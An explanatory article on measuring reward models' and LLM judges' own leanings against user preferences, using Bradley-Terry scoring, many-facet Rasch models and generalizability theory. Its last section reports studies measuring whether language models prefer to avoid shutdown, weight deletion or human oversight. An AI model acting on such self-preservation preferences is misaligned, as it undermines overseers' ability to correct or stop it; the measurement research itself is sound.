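# Separating a reward model's own leanings from the user preferences it is meant to track

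## Reward models, user preferences and rater effects

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score that predicts how much people will prefer that answer, with higher scores meaning a stronger preference. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among the answers a language model produces. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In early 2023, RLHF drew much of the interest in post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful one.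 RLHF is now one of several post-training stages, and in Lambert's account it mostly governs style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Such preferences differ from person to person. One user wants three sentences and another wants the full derivation, so a reward model that serves both has to score the same answer differently depending on who asked. Its scores can also have a *leaning*, meaning that they consistently favor or penalize some feature of answers in a way that users' preferences do not explain. Leanings about form, such as length, tone or hedging, are part of the model's house style, while those about moral, social or political substance are part of its house values.

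### Learning from pairs of answers

The training data are prompts with two answers each, one of which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked as the better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard formulation, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

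$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the predicted probability is 0.73. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only differences between scores have a probabilistic interpretation in such a model. The difference is in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

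Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty, $\log(1 + e^{r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})})$. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the answer that scored 2.0, and 1.31 if the person chose the other one. The data record which answer was chosen, but usually not why. If annotators chose longer answers because those happened to be more complete, the model can still lower the penalty by rewarding length itself, which is one way it can develop a leaning of its own.

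The scores reach the language model by several routes. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers use the same ranking to select answers for further training. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers during training and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the result that reinforcement learning approximates as

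$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of the answer before training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and $Z_x$ rescales them so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, a leaning that adds one point to the reward makes an answer with the favoured feature about 2.7 times as likely as an otherwise equal answer without it. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is 7.4. Best-of-N sampling can amplify a leaning even more, because a leaning of any size decides between two answers that otherwise tie.

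### A leaning and a preference in one score

Suppose a user has asked for short answers, and the language model has produced two correct replies, one of 40 words and one of 300. Reward model A gives the short reply 1.0 point for matching the request and the long reply 1.5 points for its length. The long reply wins by 0.5, and the developer sees only this difference. The Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a 62 percent chance that this user prefers the long reply.

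Reward model B ignores the request and has a length leaning of 0.5, so it produces exactly the same gap. The two models can be told apart only by changing the request while keeping the replies the same. If the user asks for long answers instead, model A favours the long reply by 2.5 points, while model B still favours it by 0.5. *Responsiveness* here means how far the score moves under such a change. Model A is quite responsive, but it still favours the long reply for the first user, who asked for short answers.

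That is an *override*, where the leaning outweighs a preference the user stated. Now suppose the user asked only for a correct answer and didn't mention length. Both replies qualify, and the 1.5 points for length decide between them. This is *gap-filling*, where the leaning decides because the stated criteria leave the choice open. An override is a mistake by the user's own standard, whereas gap-filling violates no stated standard. Something still has to break the tie, so the question is whose default to use. The border between the two can be vague. If a user writes "not too long", it is unclear whether 150 words is too many, and anyone who counts overrides has to decide how to read such requests first.

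Two parts of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues come close to testing these cases, though neither was designed to. One part has 160 prompts, each with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and four candidate answers, only one of which complies. The reward model with the best overall average picked the compliant answer 66 percent of the time. Some other highly ranked models picked it less than 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Some of these failures may be overrides, but others probably aren't, because a model that cannot reliably detect the letter u will miss the constraint even if it has no leaning.

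The other part, called Ties, has 102 questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The question gives no reason to prefer one color of the rainbow to another, so a model that scores "red" far above "green" is adding a leaning of its own. The leading models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties, but the score combines accuracy with spread, so it doesn't measure the size of any particular leaning.

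### The rater problem in educational testing

Examiners create the same difficulty. If a strict examiner would give an essay a 3 and a lenient one would give it a 5, the candidate's mark depends partly on which examiner reads it. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the economist F. Y. Edgeworth found in 1890 that the spread in examiners' leniency was about half the spread in candidates' ability.

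Thomas Eckes, a researcher in language testing, analyzed a case in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). Eighteen trained raters had marked essays by 307 candidates for a German language test, on a scale of four levels. Raters 13 and 03 both marked 21 of the essays. They gave the same mark to only five, and Rater 03 gave the higher mark to the other 16. Their marks still correlated at 0.66, because they put the essays in a similar order.

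Raters 13 and 16 agreed much better, on 12 essays out of 20, but they were the two strictest raters on the panel, so their agreement was not necessarily a sign of accuracy. Niu, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that raters can be highly consistent with one another while sharing a bias. Two reward models that agree can also share a bias.

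Eckes used the many-facet Rasch model to separate the effects of the raters from those of the essays. The model treats each rating as a sum of separate contributions from the candidate, the criterion and the rater, measured in logits, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The raters' severity spanned 4.64 logits, against 14.93 for the candidates' proficiency. Under the model, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks were about a hundred times greater with the most lenient rater than with the strictest. One candidate averaged 4.33 and would have received level 4. Adjusting for strict raters raised the average to 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

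The adjustment compares each rater with the panel's average, so it cannot correct for a whole panel that is too harsh. That requires an *anchor*, a set of values fixed from an outside source such as benchmark ratings by experts.

Strictness is only one of the patterns that testing researchers look for. A *rater effect* is any pattern in scores that comes from who rated and not from what was rated, and Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, lists four well-documented ones:

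- *Severity* is a rater's overall strictness: the scores are consistently lower than those of other raters or a benchmark. Its opposite is leniency.
- *Central tendency* is the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale and avoiding its ends.
- *Halo* occurs when a general impression of the work pulls the scores on distinct criteria towards each other.
- *Differential rater functioning* is extra strictness or leniency towards one identifiable kind of candidate, task or criterion, over and above the rater's overall severity.

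The length leaning in the example above is a case of differential rater functioning: the reward model is lenient towards long answers in particular.

### Trained reward models and LLM judges

Most of the recent evidence on rater effects in AI comes from *LLM judges*, which are general language models prompted to score or compare answers, often in place of a trained reward model. *GRAM* (2025) describes how the two differ in design. Developers usually fit a reward model as a scoring function, using the pairwise penalty described above. An LLM judge instead reads an instruction, the prompt and both answers, and generates a label for the better one. The distinction is becoming less clear because developers now also train *generative reward models*, which write out a critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces these models back to LLM judges.

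Reward models and LLM judges can reach similar average scores with different strengths. In the ranking by Malik and colleagues, the top reward model averaged 84 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, averaged 80. Gemini scored higher on mathematics (90 against 78) and lower on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones (81 against 98). An LLM judge's accuracy can also depend on how the question is put. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a test on research hypotheses that people had compared. Three LLM judges sometimes did worse than chance under the scoring procedure for reward models, and improved when the researchers asked them directly which hypothesis was better.

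The most thorough audit of judges as raters is Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese student essays, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their average severity spanned 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed this difference. On a set of English essays, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human raters. However, that comparison used only one pair of human raters for each group of essays, and the German panel shows that trained examiners can differ far more. Others have fitted the many-facet Rasch model to language models' ratings of hateful comments, in *Rating the Raters* (2026), and of summaries, in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026).

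Whether each rater effect carries over to a trained reward model has to be argued separately. Severity, the largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit, mostly does not, because a constant added to every score drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference, and $Z_x$ absorbs it in the formula for the trained language model. It would matter only if a developer compared raw scores with a fixed cutoff, for instance to filter training data. Bradley-Terry scores have no endpoints to avoid, so the closest equivalent to central tendency is an overall shrinking of the gaps between answers' scores, which acts like a smaller $\beta$. Halo requires separate scores on several criteria, so it does not apply to a standard reward model, which gives only one score.

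Differential rater functioning applies to reward models almost unchanged, because it concerns differences between kinds of answers, which a reward model's scores express. The methods transfer better than the numerical results do, because the evidence from judges is weakest for this effect. Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher on stronger essays in two of four English essay sets, but the pattern was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

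Human ratings used to anchor a reward model have rater effects of their own. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that 15 people had given to news summaries in an OpenAI study. T5 had the highest raw average of the trained summarizers. After correction for raters' severity and central tendency, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above the summaries written by people. The new ranking calls for some caution because they fitted the correction to each summarizer separately, so the resulting scales may not be comparable. Still, it suggests that a reward model anchored to raw human scores may reflect the raters' scoring habits.

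Besides the Rasch model, educational testing offers *generalizability theory*, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. No published study seems to have applied either method in full to a reward model that scores answers for users with different stated preferences. It is therefore still an open question whether these methods can measure a reward model's leaning separately from its response to what the user asked for, and how a developer should use that measurement for the next user.

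## Nine language models rating hate speech, analysed with a many-facet Rasch model

In *Rating the Raters*, Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol gave nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, a questionnaire about social media comments that thousands of people had already answered. Their method is close to what a developer would want to do with a reward model, because it places each model on a human scale and then examines how that model treats particular kinds of text. But people wrote the comments, so this is not a study of reward models or of LLM judges in the usual sense. Earlier, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, compared ten language models with expert essay raters and favored three of the models for their accuracy and weaker rater effects.

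The questionnaire has ten items. Nine cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defense, dehumanization, violence and genocide, with five possible responses each. The tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech (yes, no or unclear).

### The equation and an example

Write $P_k$ for the probability that rater $j$ puts comment $n$ in response category $k$ on item $i$. The many-facet Rasch model is then

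$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater picks category $k$ and not the one just below it, for instance "strongly agree" over "agree" on whether a comment is insulting. A higher category always means more hateful. The right side has four terms, all in logits:

- $\theta_n$ is the comment's score, its position on the scale from supportive to genocidal speech.
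- $\delta_i$ is the item's difficulty. Few comments call for genocide and many are disrespectful, so the genocide item has a high difficulty and the respect item a low one.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity. A rater with high severity is slow to choose the more hateful category. This runs against everyday usage, in which a "strict" moderator is one who flags a lot.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$, the extra step needed to get from one response to the next.

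In an invented example, a comment has a score of 1.0, the item has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. For a rater with severity 0, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.2. The odds are $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, so a rater choosing between the two categories on either side of the threshold picks the higher one 55 percent of the time. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of Claude Opus 4.6 at −0.49, which raises the log-odds to 0.2 + 0.49 = 0.69, the odds to 1.99 and the probability to 67 percent.

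The two sets of odds differ by a factor of $e^{0.49}$, or 1.63. Under the equation, this factor is the same for every comment, every item and every pair of neighboring categories, which makes severity easy to estimate. According to Winsteps, the software adjusts its estimates until the total score that the equation predicts for each rater, comment and item matches the observed total. A constant factor is also a strong assumption, and it fails in most of the interesting results below.

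### Anchoring the models to a human scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the human scale in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and paid 11,143 American workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate them. Each worker saw only 26 comments, so one worker's low ratings are not enough to tell whether the worker was lenient or the comments were mild.

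Kennedy and colleagues dealt with this by giving workers overlapping sets of comments. Four workers, in shifting combinations, rated each ordinary comment, and every worker also rated six comments from a shared reference set. This linked all the workers into one network, so the model could compare two workers who had no comment in common. The comment scores had a reliability of 94 percent, meaning that only about 6 percent of their variation came from estimation error. The method requires each worker to be consistent, but workers don't have to agree with each other, since two people with different severities should rate the same comment differently.

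To place the language models on this scale, Sachdeva and Boudol took the comment scores and item difficulties from the human ratings and held them fixed:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n^{H} - \delta_i^{H} - \alpha_j^{\text{LLM}} - \tau_k$$

The superscript $H$ marks the anchored values. Only the severities and thresholds are free, so any general difference between a model and the human raters must appear as severity. The fit uses 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, so the anchors should be precise.

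All nine models flagged hate speech more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 came closest to the median, with a severity of −0.18, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.26. Llama 3.3 70B was more than a logit below zero, and its odds of choosing the more hateful of two categories were over three times those of a rater with severity 0. In a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index also had higher severity (a correlation of 0.52), which put them nearer to the human raters. Better judgment could explain this, but so could changes in post-training or the spread of reasoning models, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

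Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the equation again with no anchor, using only the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916) but agreed less on the items. With the scales matched at the sentiment item, the milder items had similar spacing on both, but dehumanization, violence and genocide sat much higher on the models' scale. The direct hate speech question moved down, becoming easier to endorse relative to other items.

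Two comments illustrate the difference. One uses profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. Among human raters, 65 percent called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. The other describes violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both groups called it violent, but 75 percent of the people also called it genocidal, while only one model did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe items more literally but apply the general label of hate speech to almost any negative language near a targeted group, perhaps because of safety training.

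If the scale is built only from the models' ratings, that literal reading becomes part of the item difficulties. It then looks like a property of the questionnaire, and no single model stands out for it. Similarly, if several reward models shared a bias toward long answers, a developer who compared them only with one another would not detect it.

### Response categories out of order

The thresholds $\tau_k$ should rise from one category to the next, because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving from "neither" to "agree". Suppose an item has three categories, and the comment's score minus difficulty and severity is 0.5. With thresholds of −1 and +1, the low, middle and high categories have probabilities of 12, 55 and 33 percent. If the two thresholds are swapped, the probabilities become 23, 14 and 63 percent. The middle category is then never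 the most likely one, whatever the comment's score, so the item works almost like a yes-or-no question.

For the nine models, the thresholds on dehumanization, violence and genocide were in no consistent order, and insult and status each had one step out of place. These problems were hard to see in ordinary agreement statistics. On the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the models and 0.70 for the human raters (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Raters who all jump from the bottom category to the top one can agree very well without using the categories in between as intended.

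The human raters had trouble with these items too, and the human-only fit collapsed the responses to five of the ten items, including violence and genocide, into two categories each. Disordered thresholds are therefore not unique to language models, and they are a reason to check any judge that scores on a five-point scale. The problem doesn't apply to a standard reward model, because it returns a continuous number instead of choosing a category.

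### What overall severity hides

One severity per rater cannot represent a rater who is quick to flag one kind of comment and slow to flag another. To allow for that, Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction term, first between models and items:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n^{H} - \delta_i^{H} - (\alpha_j^{\text{LLM}} + \mu_{ij}) - \tau_k$$

If $\mu_{ij}$ is zero, the language model rates item $i$ as its overall severity predicts. A positive value means it endorses the item less readily than predicted, and a negative value means more readily. Of the 90 terms (nine models by ten items), 30 differed significantly from zero. The terms for the hate speech question were negative for all nine models, and those for dehumanization, violence and genocide were mostly positive. A model's overall severity therefore combines a greater readiness to apply the general label of hate speech with, usually,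 a lower readiness to identify these specific elements.

A second interaction, $\beta_{jm}$, replaces the item with the group $m$ that the comment targets. This is differential rater functioning, and the target group is analogous to length or tone for a reward model.

Suppose a model has an overall severity of 0, the same as a typical human rater, but an interaction of −0.4 for comments about Muslims and +0.4 for comments about gay people. It rates two comments that the human scale scores as equally hateful, with the values from the earlier example. Its log-odds of choosing the more hateful category are 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for the comment about Muslims and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for the comment about gay people. The odds are therefore 1.82 and 0.82, a ratio of 2.2 between comments that should be treated the same. The average over all comments doesn't show this difference because the two interactions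 cancel.

The signs in the invented example match the study's results. All nine models had a lower threshold than expected for flagging comments about Muslims, and most also did for comments about Jews. Their threshold was generally higher than expected for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold than expected and the less capable ones a lower threshold. Of the 126 interactions (nine models by 14 groups), 82 were significant.

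The study marks terms as significant at levels as loose as $p<0.1$, where chance alone would produce about nine significant results among the 90 item terms and 13 among the 126 group terms. The fit probably also treats the anchored comment scores as exact, although some comments in the larger set had only four human raters. That would make the tests find significance somewhat too easily. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the results. Joint tests over each whole set of interactions gave $p$-values far below one in a million.

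With the questions in reverse order, from genocide first to sentiment last, most models became less likely to flag hate speech. The shift was significant for the four least capable models, cutting the odds of moving up a category by factors from 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). In logits that is 0.27 to 0.61, which is large compared with the differences in severity between most of the models. The reversed prompt also left out an example that the original had attached to the dehumanization item, so the shift may not be due to order alone. When the researchers asked each question in a separate prompt, the ranking of the models mostly held, but MiniMax moved from −0.40 to −1.03. A developer who wants to measure a model's leaning would have to vary the prompt as well, to avoid mistaking effects of the wording for the leaning.

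On an anchored scale, an interaction measures how a model differs from the people whose ratings supplied the anchor, and those people had sensitivities of their own. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied 4,276 annotators of the same corpus who had rated comments about both Black people and white people, and estimated each annotator's severity separately for the two targets. The odds of a more hateful rating when the target was Black, relative to when the target was white, were 1.42 times as high for the median Black annotator and 0.97 times as high for the median white annotator. Sensitivity also differed significantly by annotators' political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation.

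Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this "bias" because they don't think there is a true rating that either group departs from. The human fit corrects for each annotator's overall severity but not for these group-specific shifts, so a panel with a different make-up would give somewhat different comment scores, and every $\beta_{jm}$ for the language models would change too. For a reward model, which tendencies count as leanings depends partly on whose ratings are used as the anchor.

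### One shared quality, or several

The equation gives each comment a single score. Raters may differ in how high a score they require before they flag a comment, but the score must represent the same quality for all of them. On any item, the difference between two raters' log-odds is $\alpha_2 - \alpha_1$ for every comment, so under the equation both raters should put any two comments in the same order. If one rater thinks that contempt for a group's politics is racism and the other thinks it is ordinary opinion, they may reliably order some pairs of comments in opposite ways, and adjusting for severity cannot remove that disagreement.

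This is the main objection to using the model on contested values, and some evidence suggests the problem is real. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments on immigration as racist or not. The number each person labeled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575, which a difference in strictness could explain. But their model, which infers from the data how many scales the annotators need, estimated two, with six people on one and four on the other.

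The two scales correlated at 0.60, so the groups judged most comments in broadly similar ways. They disagreed mostly about comments that mixed political opinion with implicit hostility. The ten annotators had similar social backgrounds, which suggests that a more varied panel might split further. The evidence for groups is limited by the small number of annotators and by a method that assigns each person wholly to one scale. The paper compares the fit of correlated and uncorrelated versions of the model but does not directly test two scales against one.

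The problem is worse for reward models that serve different users. A user who wants blunt answers and a user who wants gentle ones differ in which answers they rank first, not in how good an answer must be to deserve a high score.

The Winsteps page gives Rasch researchers' standard reply. Statisticians usually take the data as given and look for a model that fits them, whereas Rasch researchers start from the quality they want to measure and treat ratings that don't fit the equation as information about something else, such as bored students or a wrong answer key. On this view, a poor fit is a finding about the raters or the items, and adding parameters to remove it would discard that finding. Sachdeva and Boudol take the same position.

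*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the equation separately to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to the ratings of 17 small open-weight language models. It then measured the residuals, meaning how far the ratings of each summary on each of four dimensions were from the equation's predictions. The two panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their residuals correlated at only 0.09. With only the three expert human raters and the seven larger models, the quality correlation rose to 0.69 while the residual correlation stayed at 0.09.

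Part of that gap is probably noise, because a residual averaged over three or eight people is not very stable. Noise is a less likely explanation for the pattern across dimensions. For factual consistency, 75 percent of summaries had above-median residuals among the language models, against 51 percent among people. For coherence, the percentages were 35 and 57. So the models' ratings were unusually erratic on whether a summary was faithful to its source, and a developer could send those cases to human reviewers.

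The Rasch reply, then, seems right as a way of finding out that one scale is not enough. It also offers a partial remedy when researchers can name the source of the misfit. If they suspect that target group or answer length matters, they can add an interaction for it and estimate its size, as with $\beta_{jm}$ above. But they can't add an interaction for a division that no one has thought of. The approach of Cucco and colleagues has the advantage there because it looks for groups without requiring researchers to specify what separates them. A developer also can't work out from misfit whose order of the comments or answers to use when two groups order them differently.

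Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove raters who seemed to have given poor-quality labels. This is sensible with paid online workers, some of whom will click at random. But a rater with a coherent minority view can also fit the common scale badly, and removing that rater makes opinion look more one-dimensional than it is.

John Michael Linacre, who developed the many-facet model, asks in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* whether raters are independent experts, each with something to add, or scoring machines that should all return the same true rating. He finds that examiners are usually told to be both. The hierarchical model he discusses assumes an ideal rating from which each rater departs, which makes sense for a grammar test but is hard to defend for a moral judgment. Newer versions of the many-facet model drop other assumptions.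 *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that a constant severity for each rater may be unrealistic, and reviews models that also let raters differ in consistency. These extensions describe more exactly how raters use a scale, but whether raters share the same scale is a separate problem.

### Severity, halo and new versions in essay scoring

Essay scoring is an easier case for the method because examiners agree much more about good writing than the public does about racism. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules for the essay audit. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference on the Portuguese essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, scoring 189 points below the reference on a 1,000-point scale, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, scoring 30 points above it.

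Both this audit and the hate speech study included Claude Opus 4.6. It scored essays 147 points below the human reference, but it chose the more hateful categories more readily than the median person. A general habit of giving high or low numbers can't produce both results. Sunkavalli found similar instability within essay scoring. When the judges gave the same essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A severity estimate therefore applies only to a judge using a particular rubric, and a developer can't assume it holds for other rubrics.

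The Rasch equation fitted these data poorly. Infit, a common measure of fit, compares the squared residuals with the values the equation predicts and should be around 1. Here it ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were more predictable than independent ratings would be, probably because each judge's five scores for an essay were correlated. Sunkavalli treats the fitted model only as a description and checks every conclusion about severity against plain averages. That was possible because every judge had scored every essay three times. Human panels rarely score every item, but a reward model easily can, so anyone who fits a Rasch model to one should be able to make the same check.

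Scores that move together can also be a sign of halo. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's five scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. In the pre-registered comparison, the average was 0.26 for the judges on Portuguese essays and 0.15 for human raters on two sets of English essays, which suggested that judges had more halo than people. In a later check, the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The judges' medians were then 0.19 and 0.37 on the two sets, while the human raters' values were between 0.36 and 0.59.

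The direction had reversed, partly because the human figures rose when the people and the judges were fitted jointly. A rater's residuals depend on which other raters are in the analysis, so halo values from different studies are not comparable, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each of the five scores in a separate call worked fairly well as a practical remedy, cutting the median halo among the cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

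The results on model versions are less ambiguous. All five changes of version shifted the average score by more than chance would allow:

| Version change | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

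The two steps in the Sonnet family went in opposite directions, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Agreement between judge and human scores changed measurably in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the shifts, but the small one between the Opus versions needed about 100. The severities that Sachdeva and Boudol estimated for the models of early 2026 are probably a poor guide to the models that have since replaced them.

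An additional experiment, not pre-registered, tested how much correcting for severity reduces the judges' errors. Without correction, their typical error against the human scores was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced it to 160, and a correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before correction. After the offset correction, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent.

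The correction removed the worst of the unfairness at the pass mark, but most of the error remained. Some of it comes from error in the human scores, and some from disagreement about particular essays, which no constant can fix. The Portuguese judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human reference on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Sunkavalli warns that regression to the mean inflates these two figures, because extreme human scores are often partly due to luck. A constant offset cancels in a reward model's comparisons, so any leaning would be in the remaining error.

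### Correcting the human ratings themselves

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 15 human raters, who had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a simple baseline. When two people had rated the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate.

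Their version of the equation gives each rater a separate set of thresholds:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and the only change to the equation's structure is the extra $j$ on the threshold. A rater whose thresholds lie far apart gives middling scores to all but very good or very bad summaries, which is how the equation represents central tendency. Rater 10 stood out as both severe and central. Two models trained with human feedback rose to the top after correction, and Rater 10 was among those who had scored the larger one. Those harsh, middling scores had lowered the model's raw average, and the correction attributed them to the rater instead.

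The new ranking, like the hate speech scale, can be trusted only as far as the overlap between raters allows, and many of the summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a single fit that included the source of the summary as a facet, which would have put all 19 sources on a common scale, but the data were not enough to identify its parameters. They present the result as a proof of concept. Kennedy and colleagues planned their overlap before collecting ratings, and a developer who wants a corrected anchor for a reward model would need to do the same.

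Even a well-linked version of this correction would handle only severity and central tendency. The equation has no term for how a rater responds to a feature of the summary, such as its length. If all 15 raters gave longer summaries higher marks regardless of content, $\theta_n$ would include that preference as if it were quality, and a reward model with the same preference would look calibrated against the corrected scores. Detecting the preference would require an outside standard that length does not affect, or summaries that differ only in length.

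## AI preferences measured with five instruments, analysed with generalizability theory

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater its own estimate, such as a severity of −0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, instead divides the variation in the whole set of scores among its possible sources. It then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more raters, questions or repetitions. A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers could use such a prediction, because the finding might hold only for the prompts tested.

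*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) shows how the method works, although it studies AI welfare and involves no reward model. AI welfare researchers try to measure what language models prefer, such as whether a model would accept being shut down, and their results disagree. One group reported that models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. Another found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of the model-category combinations it tested. The two groups used different models, outcomes and ways of asking, so readers couldn't tell which difference explained the disagreement. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the way of asking.

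### The crossed design

Hung calls each way of asking an instrument, and used five:

- a forced choice between two described states of the world
- a ramp with numbers, on which the model collects points until a rising cost makes it stop
- the same kind of ramp with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another
- a request to predict which of two options the model is about to choose

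The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, repetitive work and free time. The study measured eight models on every outcome with every instrument, five times each, giving 3,000 possible scores. Because every combination occurs, the design is *crossed*. If some models had answered only forced choices and the others only ramps, a difference between the two groups could have come from the models or from the instruments.

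The analysis needs a score in every cell, but three models had missing scores. Hermes 3 often ran past the length limit, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 percent of the questions, and Llama 3.1 70B was also missing some cells. Hung dropped all three, so the results cover only GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What each variance component means

A variance component is the part of the variation in scores that is due to one facet or one combination of facets. Hung's shares were:

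| Source of variation | Share | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | Some outcomes score higher than others with every model and instrument |
| Instrument by outcome | 29.7% | An instrument raises or lowers the score of an outcome for all models alike |
| Model by outcome | 2.7% | A model scores an outcome higher or lower than other models do, on every instrument |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 18.6% | A model scores an outcome unusually high or low on one instrument only |
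| Repetition | 31.1% | The same model gives a different score when asked the same thing again |

The method calculates the estimates from the bottom row up. Scores from the five repetitions within a cell had a variance of 0.328 in standardized units, so chance alone gives an average of five scores a variance of 0.328/5, or 0.066. If the cell averages vary by more than chance and the simpler terms can explain, the method assigns the excess to the three-way interaction. It then does the same for the two-way interactions and the main effects.

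The main effect of the model is missing from the table because Hung's scoring removes it. The instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have an average of zero and the same spread. Suppose one model scores three outcomes at 1, 2 and 6 and another scores them at −4, −3 and 1. After subtracting each model's own average, both have −2, −1 and 3, although the first model accepted everything more readily. Because every model averages zero on every instrument, the components for model, instrument and model by instrument are zero by construction and are not evidence that the models were equally willing.

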